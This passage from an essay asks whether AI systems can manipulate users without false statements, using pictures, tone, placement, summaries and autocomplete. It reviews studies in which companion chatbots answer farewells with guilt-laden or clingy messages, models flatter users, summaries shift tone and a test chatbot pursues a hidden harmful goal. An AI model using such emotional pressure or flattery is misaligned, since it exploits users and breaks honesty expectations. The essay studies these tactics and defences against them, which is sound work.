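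On the propositional account, people's liking always follows from a belief about how two things are related. When they seem to respond to the pairing alone, they have remembered only part of the belief, for instance that the sunscreen is connected with cancer but not that it prevents cancer. Stahl and Aust offer a third view, in which people store the pairing as an ordinary memory and consult it when they make a judgement.

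The research on awareness fits the propositional and memory accounts better, since a belief or memory about a pairing normally requires noticing it. The warning experiment fits the associative account better. Gawronski and Brannon reasoned that if partial memory were the cause, concentrating on the words should have improved people's memory and weakened the effect of the pairing, which didn't happen. Hütter and Sweldens's *u* once looked like good evidence for association too, but it is hard to use that way because it also appeared in an experiment without pictures. Some researchers doubt that any experiment can show which account is right, because either side can explain a contrary result by adding an assumption.

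The answer matters for honesty norms because a belief, unlike a mere association, can be false. If users infer something about account A from the photograph, the pairing begins to resemble an implied claim. The instructions in the experiment with 188 people described one such inference, that companies may spend more on advertising products that have already sold well. A user who reasons this way will take a handsome photograph as a sign of a successful account. That might be sensible when photographs are expensive, but an AI system can produce one for any account at almost no cost. A norm against misleading implied claims could reasonably cover a page designed to exploit that inference.

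However, even under the propositional account, a pairing doesn't always amount to a false claim. The user may believe only that "account A appeared with a happy family", which is true. Liking A more for that reason is poor reasoning, but the assistant hasn't led the user to believe anything false. The same is true under the memory account, since what the user remembers really happened.

If the photograph influences a user only by association, there is no belief to correct. The user could agree that the photograph is no evidence about the interest rate and still feel warmer towards account A. Adding a true statement to the page might not help, but removing the photograph or giving account B an equally pleasant one would. A rule for this case would have to govern which pictures the assistant chooses, whatever the user believes about them. The same page could also influence one user by inference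 and another by association, and an inspector who saw only the page couldn't tell which had happened.

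## What have AI systems been shown to do by these means?

Researchers chose the pictures in the experiments on pairing, but AI systems can now choose the pictures, wording, tone and layout of an answer themselves. Researchers have begun to measure the effects of these choices, and most of the evidence so far concerns words.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the general evidence on manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In laboratory experiments, AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's beliefs. In one experiment with 76,977 people, an AI's arguments about a policy issue moved opinions by about 12 percentage points. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. For example, AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. One reason may be that reaching an audience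 often costs more than producing the content. An assistant comparing savings accounts doesn't face the cost of reaching an audience, because the user came to it.

These experiments mostly tested arguments, so statements account for at least part of the persuasion they measured. If a chatbot persuades someone of a wrong answer to a trivia question, a norm about false statements already applies. But models become more persuasive when developers train them on feedback about whether they convinced the user, which supports the worry that an assistant could learn which pictures persuade people.

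### Summaries that change the tone

A model that summarises a text has to choose what to stress, so summaries are a good place to look for framing. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families on product reviews and news interviews in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. About 26% of the summaries changed the tone of the original, for example from positive to neutral or from neutral to negative. About 10% noticeably favoured the beginning of the text.

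The researchers then gave 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is about 31 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%.

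This is a very large effect, but it comes from unusual summaries. The researchers picked examples in which the tone had changed sharply, such as from negative to positive, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that only 1% to 2% of summaries of electronics reviews changed that way. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

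The experiment also probably tested more than framing. A summary that turns a complaint into a recommendation misreports what the reviewer thought, and a reviewer who sent the product back could reasonably call it false. An honesty norm that covers implied claims would already apply to such a summary.

Another example from the earlier version is closer to selective emphasis. A reviewer calls a tablet fun and useful, praises it at some length, lists its faults and decides to return it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the customisation and the apps, then the faults and the return, but leaves out most of the praise. The researchers' classifier rated the review neutral and the summary negative, although the review supports everything in the summary. The two texts still contain different facts, unlike a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate.

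Telling a model to be neutral didn't help much. When the researchers instructed one model not to omit parts of a review or alter its tone, the share of summaries with a changed tone rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. Their most effective method for product reviews lowered that share to 13.6% but raised the share that relied heavily on the beginning of the review from 7% to 18%.

A summary can also mislead because of what its sources have in common. Zhai and Ching (2026) studied Amazon's AI review summaries and concluded that they give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews tend to resemble one another. This can help a dishonest seller even if nobody intended it. But the underlying problem is the false reviews, so this isn't a clean case of persuasion without assertion either.

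### Suggestions that people write into their own text

Writing assistants influence people by proposing words for them to use. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about contentious issues, such as the death penalty, while an assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most hadn't noticed the bias. An earlier experiment with 1,506 people, included in a review by Bengio and colleagues, found a shift of 13 percentage points after about five minutes of writing about social media.

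Biased AI writing suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. This is some of the best evidence that how an AI system delivers its words can matter as well as what they say. One explanation is that people who accept a suggestion write the biased view themselves, which can change what they think. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

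In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and by analysing records of 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused, typically for about two seconds. Many writers hadn't finished working out their own ideas by then, so they started judging the assistant's ideas instead and building on the ones they agreed with. They still felt in full control because they could edit the text.

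Seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this correlation may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. But the interviews suggest that the assistant also influenced what people wrote about by drawing their attention to particular topics.

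A suggestion of this kind is hard to classify. If a user types "Social media is" and the assistant proposes "making us lonelier", the assistant is offering words for the user to assert, as a speechwriter does, without asserting them itself. A norm on the assistant's own assertions would therefore miss the suggestion, even though it influences the user only through words. OpenAI's rule against steering users to serve the assistant's own agenda fits better, unless the operator chose the bias.

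### Pictures, songs and voices

The representative experiments that Bengio and colleagues list used documents, written arguments, conversations and writing suggestions. They do not estimate how much an AI-made picture, song or voice changes what people like. The closest guide is still research on human-made material. A photograph on a loan letter should affect clients in much the same way whether a photographer or a model made it, provided it looks the same to them.

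Knowing that AI made a picture may not protect people much. In one experiment in the same review, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. According to the review, labelling content as AI-generated also hasn't proved effective at reducing manipulation. This makes sense for the sunlit family on the savings page, since the scene may be just as pleasant to someone who knows AI made it.

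Politicians have used AI-made images and music that make few or no claims. During Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, Prabowo Subianto's campaign used AI tools to turn him into a chubby-cheeked cartoon. Prabowo is a former general whom human rights groups have accused of abuses. The cartoon made him look cuddly without denying those accusations. He won, though that doesn't show the cartoon helped.

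In February 2025, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video that showed Gaza as a glittering beach resort with a golden statue of Trump, set to a cheerful song about him. Its makers later said they had meant it as satire. Viewers could take the video as a promise about Gaza's future, but much of its appeal or offensiveness lay in its mood, which a reply such as "There is no statue" would not address.

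Both examples are content that someone commissioned or borrowed, not an assistant speaking in its own voice. They show that campaigns and politicians think such material is worth using, but measuring its effect would take an experiment.

### Guilt and longing in companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user on six popular apps, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before each farewell. The chatbots answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with an emotionally manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

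The 37% figure doesn't show how often people encounter this behaviour, because many users leave without saying goodbye. Between 12% and 23% of the conversations in three other chatbot collections included a farewell. The share was higher in longer conversations, so the most engaged users may see these messages most often.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though this could still mean only a few extra messages, since people who have just said goodbye usually don't write much more. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to see the chatbot as manipulative and to want to stop using it, especially when its language was needy or coercive.

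This is stronger evidence of influence without false belief than the experiments on summaries, because someone who stays to tell a chatbot off for being clingy hasn't necessarily been misled about anything. But some of the messages do state or imply claims. "I exist solely for you" is a false statement if the app has other customers, and a message that promises one more thing before the user goes implies that the chatbot has something to tell them. A norm on stated and implied claims could cover both of these and still allow "You're leaving already?", which asserts nothing.

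The cause of this behavior is harder to establish. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. But a chatbot could also have learned clingy farewells from the human conversations in its training data. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, distinguishes risks researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from risks they infer from companies' incentives.

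Users can also feel guilty without a manipulative message. In the interviews for *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a man called John says he feels guilty for falling asleep too early to spend time with his AI companion. A student called Lisa feels guilty about asking hers to summarise an article, since that is "an order to a robot". Banning guilt-inducing farewells wouldn't remove this feeling, which seems to come from the relationship itself.

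Flattery is another kind of emotional influence, but it works mainly through statements. The Transmitter describes a study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models "objective" or "honest". Honesty norms already cover a model telling users they were right when they weren't, but they are harder to apply to an encouraging tone that asserts nothing.

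### Where the answer sits on the page

Bengio and colleagues note that many companies have begun to put sponsored content in AI conversations. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how much a message's position matters, apart from its content, using AI summaries rather than advertisements. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

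A summary about benefits shifted attitudes towards its stance by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no summary, and one about harms shifted them by 0.27. Moving the summary from the middle to the top increased the shift by 0.10 for benefits, which could have been chance, and by 0.17 for harms. Where the summary appeared had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

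If the summaries had the same wording in both positions, the extra 0.10 and 0.17 came from placement alone. People might have been more likely to read a summary at the top, or they might have taken its position as a sign that it was important. Only the second explanation involves anything like an implied claim.

An advertisement in a chatbot's answer raises a similar question. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a sponsored result at the top of a search page influenced what people chose. A user may also read an advertisement inside an answer as the assistant's own recommendation. A good experiment would vary the advertisement's position but not its wording, and ask users whether they thought the assistant was recommending the product. If changing the position increased sales only among users who thought so, the problem would be a false impression, which a clear label might fix.

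### Showing users which tactics are in play

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested whether users can resist an AI system's influence when they see it pointed out on screen. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might push them towards high-risk decisions.

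Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It put a small tag under each manipulative reply, showing whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. When participants clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and explained what hidden goal it might serve.

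Participants rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, they moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78% (*d* = 0.50).

This is a much better result than the warnings about biased writing suggestions achieved. One possible reason is that DISARM pointed to particular words as people read them. It also told users about the chatbot's hidden goals, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming the tactics alone would have been enough. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change simply because the interface told them the chatbot was manipulative.

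The chatbot planned its tactics before writing each reply, and DISARM's interface took its tags from that plan, which a real product wouldn't have. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. Both groups of participants also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warnings would put people off honest advice.

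The participants' replies suggest another difficulty for pictures and music. Among people using DISARM, about 28% of messages argued with the substance of the chatbot's advice, while fewer than 5% challenged its motives. A photograph of a sunlit family contains no claim to argue with, unlike a statement that a risky investment is safe. Telling users about the operator's commission might still help, because they can take it into account.

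### How to isolate the effect

Most of these experiments changed both what the AI system said and how it said it. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), research on language models' own decisions has a similar problem, because it tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes to the facts.

The problem is serious because a bare statement can have a large effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the system's answer differed from theirs, and 0.3% of the time when it matched. If two versions of a page differ by one sentence, that sentence could easily have more effect than the pictures.

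To measure the effect of pictures alone, researchers would have to keep every sentence the same. For the savings page, they could have the assistant write one comparison and show it to every user, since a model may word its answer differently each time. They would then randomly assign users to see the sunlit family beside account A and the grey street beside account B, or the other way round. A third group could see no pictures. Everyone would rate how much they liked each account.

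The numbers here are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Picture beside A | Picture beside B | Liking for A minus liking for B |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit family | Grey street | +0.5 |
| Grey street | Sunlit family | +0.1 |
| None | None | +0.3 |

The last row shows that people slightly prefer account A based on its terms. The pictures add 0.2 to that preference in the first row and subtract 0.2 in the second. Since the words are identical and the versions were assigned at random, the 0.4 gap between the first two rows estimates the effect of swapping the pictures.

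The researchers should also ask users which account is safer and which charges lower fees. If swapping the pictures changed those answers, users might be reading a claim into the photographs. If it changed only how much they liked the accounts, a norm about false beliefs would not apply. Using several sunny and several grey pictures would help, because a single pair might have an unusual feature, such as a family that looks rich.

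The same method works for music, by playing the piano music with one account and then the other. To test voices, an actor or a speech model could read one script in a warm tone and then in a flat one. Tone is much harder to separate from content in written chat, because it comes from the words.

### How many people the test would need

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, *d*. If each group has *n* people, the standard error of *d* is about √(2/*n*). The standard error measures how much *d* would vary by chance from one experiment to the next.

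By the usual standard, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. So *d* must equal 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × 2.80² ÷ *d*², or about 15.7 ÷ *d*².

| True effect (*d*) | People per group | A comparable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 100 | Pleasant instead of unpleasant pictures in the flu-drug experiment |
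| 0.35 | About 130 | What Smith and colleagues assumed when planning DISARM |
| 0.2 | About 400 | Practical uses of pairing in the 2025 meta-analysis |
| 0.1 | About 1,600 | Moving a summary about benefits to the top of the page |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Xu and colleagues had about 400 people for each version of their search page, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 but not one of 0.1. Their non-significant result for summaries about benefits is therefore weak evidence that position made no difference.

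Detecting a change in what people do can take far more participants. Researchers would need about 50,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in applications from 8.5% to 9%, roughly the photograph's effect in the South African loan experiment. Few universities could persuade 100,000 people to choose a real savings account for an experiment, but a company with a million users could run the same test on a tenth of them.

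## Which theories of manipulation apply when nobody is deceived?

Suppose a company ran that test and found that the sunlit family brought account A more customers without changing what anyone believed about fees or safety. Nobody has deceived those customers, but whether the company has manipulated them depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

A designer at the company might have picked the photograph and the piano because they would make people like A more. Or an automated system might have tried thousands of layouts and kept whichever ones earned the most commission, producing the same page without anyone having planned it. In both cases the user reads accurate terms, believes nothing false about either account, and opens A partly because it feels nicer.

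In 1980 Robert Goodin defined political manipulation as power that someone uses deceptively and against what the target would otherwise have wanted. Under this definition, there is no manipulation without deception. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, objects that some standard examples of manipulation don't seem deceptive. In the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and it is hard to find anything deceptive in an appeal to the fear of nuclear war. The example is imperfect because a voiceover also implied that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Nagging and peer pressure are clearer examples because they involve no claim at all.

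### Influence that gets round reason

People often describe manipulation as bypassing reason. The clearest example comes from popular stories about subliminal advertising, in which a hidden "Drink Coke" message sends viewers to the shop without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such stories almost certainly exaggerate wildly. If manipulation had to bypass deliberation that completely, a guilt trip wouldn't count, and neither would the savings page, because its users still compare the accounts before they choose.

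A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation. The photograph would qualify, but so would a graphic warning that tells smokers nothing new, or asking a bully to imagine being bullied. Few people would call the last two manipulation. One could reply that fear of lung cancer is rational because it fits the facts. But then applying the theory requires deciding which emotional appeals fit the facts, which is close to the question the theory was meant to answer.

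*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Under this definition, someone can manipulate people through their desires and emotions without causing any false belief.

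On this basis, Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating customers, though perhaps for a good enough reason. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it encourages people to slow down and think.

The savings page is closer to the cafeteria than to the label. Users can see the photograph, but the test concerns its effect on their choice, and people seem to be poor judges of that. Context also matters. Someone looking at a bank's poster could easily work out that the family is there to make the account attractive, but someone who has asked an assistant to compare two accounts has less reason to wonder why one of them is shown with a sunny photograph. So the designer probably manipulates many users of the page but few readers of the poster.

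Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, Zaire is an online marketer and an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless. The marketers seem to have manipulated her openly.

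Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence theory makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. Under the theory, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it. This seems to give victims a duty to protect themselves. It also encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

Susser and colleagues regard the attempt to hide an influence as central to manipulation, so on their view the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. That doesn't resolve Zaire's case, because her marketers weren't hiding much. Susser and colleagues say people can usually reflect on open influences and allow for them. Research on pairing gives some reason to doubt this psychological claim, since warning people about a pairing did not measurably weaken its effect.

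Other philosophers think manipulation requires a hidden intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The savings page would count as manipulation on this view, because the assistant seems to be giving neutral advice while the company is after a commission. But the photograph has little to do with this verdict, which would be the same for a page of plain text and would change if a line at the top disclosed the commission. The theory also leaves out the teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the teenager's intention is obvious.

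The automated version of the page is a difficult case for theories that require manipulation to be intentional, because a system that only keeps profitable layouts may not intend anything. Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people covertly. On their definition, the company using the system may be the manipulator if it set the system to find out what sways people and didn't tell them.

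### Faulty feelings and faulty attention

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery that can affect desires and emotions as well as beliefs. On his view, each of these has ideals, and to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the decision they face. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

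Noggle illustrates the point about desires with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway. If this was conditioning, Skinner came to want to move without believing he had any reason to. The students manipulated him by creating that mismatch, and they didn't need to give him a false belief.

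How this applies to the savings page depends on what the user thinks of the accounts. Suppose account B pays 4% and account A pays 3.5%, and the user knows that B is better. If the sunshine still makes the user want A, their desire conflicts with their judgement, as Skinner's did. But if the two accounts are equally good, wanting A doesn't conflict with anything the user believes, and Noggle accepts that conditioning doesn't always produce irrational desires.

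The page might still be manipulative in how it directs the user's attention. In another of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. A photograph of a happy family that draws the user's attention away from the withdrawal penalty does something similar.

Theorists of this kind disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's early theory uses the manipulator's ideals, so a designer who sincerely thinks a warm feeling is a fine basis for choosing a bank wouldn't be manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna uses an objective standard, which would make the designer's sincerity irrelevant. Anne Barnhill adds that the influence must make people fall short of ideals in ways that go against their self-interest, either typically or in the particular case. The page is manipulative on Barnhill's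 definition if it steers people towards the worse account, but perhaps not if the accounts are equal.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that manipulators usually don't aim to make anyone fall short of an ideal. A cafeteria manager wants children to eat salad, and any flaw in how they choose it is a side effect. Likewise, the designer of the savings page wants commissions and would be just as happy if users chose account A after careful thought. But the designer can't dismiss users' unfounded liking for A as a side effect, because the photograph earns money only if it makes people like A more without giving them a reason to.

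A more serious problem is that peer pressure and nagging don't seem to trick anyone. In his later Mistake Account (2025), summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle tries to solve this by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief, feeling or pattern of attention. It can also be akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as people often do when they give in to nagging. A user who judges account B to be better but opens A anyway has made an akratic mistake.

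Critics doubt that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment). For the savings page, the more pressing doubt is whether people make a mistake at all when they let a pleasant picture decide between two equally good accounts, since they have to break the tie somehow.

The early theory defines manipulation as an attempt, so it seems to require someone who is trying. The Mistake Account is about how an influence operates, so it is easier to apply to an automated system that reliably leads people into mistakes without trying to.

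### Does the sunshine follow the facts?

Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The target of such influence can still reason well. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because that wins elections. The voters respond sensibly to those arguments, but the politician isn't guided by them and would presumably drop them if they stopped winning votes.

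An inspector could test the savings page by changing the terms so that account B becomes the better choice, leaving the commission on A, and seeing whether the sunny photograph moves to B. If it stays with A, the influence follows the company's income and not the user's reasons. If it moves, the photograph still has no bearing on interest rates, but it at least points users towards the account they have reason to choose. The test would work on an automated system as well as on a human designer, although showing that a failure was deliberate would take more evidence.

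Massimo Renzo's theory (2025) covers more cases. On Renzo's view, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. This may lead people to do something they have no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose account A is the better one, and the user opens it because of the sunlit family. Renzo could still count this as manipulation, because the user didn't choose the account for its terms. Tarsney's definition requires a choice the user wouldn't endorse after careful thought, so it would not count this case as manipulation.

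The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "reasons" can mean several things. Objective reasons depend on the facts, while subjective reasons depend on what a person believes. If account B raised its rate this morning and the user hasn't heard, the user has an objective reason to choose B but a subjective reason to choose A. Anyone who defines manipulation as interfering with people's reasons has to specify which kind they mean.

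This matters less than it might for the savings page, because the photograph isn't a reason of either kind. A picture of a stranger on a sunny afternoon doesn't make an account better, and the user doesn't believe that it does. When the two accounts are equal, it is still hard to say what the right reason for choosing A over B would have been.

Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately" fails to track reasons, and Renzo's definition refers to "intentionally" interfering. Taken literally, neither definition covers the automated version of the page unless the company intends that failure or interference.

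### Not caring whether people see their reasons

Klenk thinks these theories put too much weight on what manipulators are trying to do and too little on what they neglect. On Klenk's account, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons that person might have for it. Roughly, the manipulator would use the method even if it showed the person no reason at all. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

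The designer of the savings page fits this description. The designer chose the photograph because it earned more than the alternatives, and would have chosen a chart of the fees if that had earned more. It doesn't matter whether the user noticed the photograph's effect, whether account A was the worse choice, or whether liking A was a mistake. The page counts as manipulative more clearly under this theory than under any of the others.

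Klenk's theory still allows pictures and displays of feeling, which Klenk says can help people recognise their reasons. A photograph of the queue outside a bank's only branch might do this for someone who often needs to withdraw cash. Sellers also don't have to care about their customers' goals. A marketer whose poster sets out the real benefits of a medicine isn't manipulating anyone, even if the marketer has no interest in what readers want from life.

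The definition may be too broad, since it seems to cover a café owner who chooses a playlist to keep customers in their seats, without any concern for revealing reasons. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and that lovers may legitimately manipulate each other. Such influence is wrong only where the context calls for persuasion by reasons.

This answer is sensible and explains why the photograph seems worse in a comparison someone asked for than on a poster. But it means classifying something as manipulation settles very little, because a developer would still have to decide which contexts call for reasons.

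Klenk's theory handles systems that optimise for an effect better than most theories do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a system could easily end up using forms of influence that we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require an intention. Others keep the requirement and say such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like".

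Under Klenk's definition, an investigator doesn't have to find an intention to mislead. A system that keeps layouts solely for the commission they earn is indifferent, in Klenk's sense, to whether they help users see their reasons. An auditor could test for this by offering the system two layouts, one with a clear chart of the fees and one with the sunlit family, and checking whether it always keeps whichever earns more.

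The definition doesn't fit perfectly, because it still requires something that has aims. A thermostat is also indifferent to people's reasons, but nobody would call it manipulative. One way round this is to look at the people responsible for the system. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation can consist of wanting to get one's way and being reckless about how. A company that lets a system try any layout, without checking how the successful ones work, could be reckless in this sense.

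Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, suggests asking what has happened to the user instead of what the system did. People's behaviour counts as manipulated if an injustice explains it. In Shakespeare's play, Iago schemes to convince Othello that his wife has been unfaithful. If Iago turned out to be a machine, Othello would have the same complaint about how he came to believe it. A user could also complain about the savings page even if nobody had planned it, provided the user was entitled to a comparison that didn't favour account A. The theory depends on what users are entitled to. That is as hard to settle as whether machines have intentions, though it is a more practical question.

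### Pressure, and a concept without a definition

Some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King's work on informed consent, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient takes the drug to keep the relationship pleasant. This view hardly applies to the savings page, because the user faces no penalty for choosing account B. It fits the companion apps much better, since a user who ignores a clingy farewell may feel guilty.

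Joel Rudinow's definition of manipulation covers deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness. By weaknesses, he means those that leave people unable to resist. People can evidently resist a photograph that sways only one user in two hundred, even if its designer might think of a fondness for sunny families as a weakness.

Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), gives up the search for a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks that influences count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble clear examples of it, and that what unites the examples is the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. Several features make the metaphor more apt:

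- an intention to influence the person in this mechanical way
- getting into the person's head
- exploiting psychological weaknesses
- a lack of transparency
- effects that the person doesn't want
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

The designer's page has several of these features. It works on the user's feelings, doesn't explain why A got the sunny photograph, and isn't what people expect from an even-handed comparison. Whether its effects are unwelcome depends on which account is better. A bank's poster with the same photograph is less manipulative because it surprises nobody and hides very little. The automated page may lack the intention, but it can still be fairly manipulative because no single feature is necessary.

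Cohen also denies that manipulation is inherently bad, and compares some of it to a lubricant that reduces social friction. On this view, manipulation seems worse than it is because the extreme cases come to mind first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who call something manipulation usually mean it as a criticism, and a neutral concept leaves that criticism out. Cohen can fairly answer that the criticism needs its own argument. The larger problem for rule-writers is that treating manipulation as a matter of degree gives them no line to enforce. Barnhill's more recent advice may be more useful to them. Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is enough to find the specific feature that made people complain of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem.

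### What would be wrong with it?

The simplest complaint is that the user loses money. Someone who puts $10,000 into an account paying 3.5% instead of 4% earns $50 less in the first year. But this complaint doesn't apply if the accounts are equally good. It also can't fully explain the objection to manipulation, because people object to being manipulated even when it is for their own good.

A more common complaint is that manipulation undermines autonomy, roughly a person's ability to govern their own life. Joseph Raz writes that manipulating someone "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulators leave the target a choice and usually rely on the target making one. She adds that an autonomous person wouldn't want to avoid all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it.

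Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), agree that people can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates them. They conclude that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Defenders of the autonomy complaint can answer that autonomy includes the ability to reach one's chosen goals. On that view, a user who wants the best return but opens the account with the lower rate has lost some autonomy, while a user who chooses between equal accounts has not.

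Claudia Mills has an objection to manipulation that holds whichever account is better. She argues that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason suits them as well as a good one. Renzo adds that manipulators use other people's capacity to make decisions as a tool for their own ends. The designer does this to every user of the page, whether or not the user ends up worse off. The objection is much harder to make against an automated system, which has no attitude towards people, so it would have to be directed at the company instead.

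Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. This explains the savings example better than the other complaints do. An adviser owes a client something that an advertiser doesn't owe people who walk past a poster, and favouring account A breaks the terms even if A is no worse. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right. If so, the important fact about the savings page is that the user was entitled to an impartial comparison, and it hardly matters whether we call the photograph manipulation. Gibert's critics ask for evidence that such rights exist independently of the theory. That evidence is fairly easy to provide if a company advertises impartial comparisons.

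### The old argument about advertising

Philosophers first had much of this argument about advertising. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man whose demons make him crave silk shirts at one moment and chamber pots at another. Tom Beauchamp (1984) and Roger Crisp (1987) argued that uninformative advertising can manipulate people, and others made the related criticism that it subverts people's autonomy or tampers with their desires. Some objected to misleading associations, such as the Marlboro man's link between vigor and cigarettes, which cause lung cancer.

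On the other side, Robert Arrington (1982) argued that advertising very rarely manipulates people or undermines their autonomy in practice. Michael Phillips (1997) gathered a lot of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics greatly overestimate its power.

Both sides can be largely right, because there can be something that advertising is able to do but seldom does. More recent evidence mostly supports Phillips on how powerful advertising is. Pairing has had small effects in practice, and so did the photograph on the South African loan letter.

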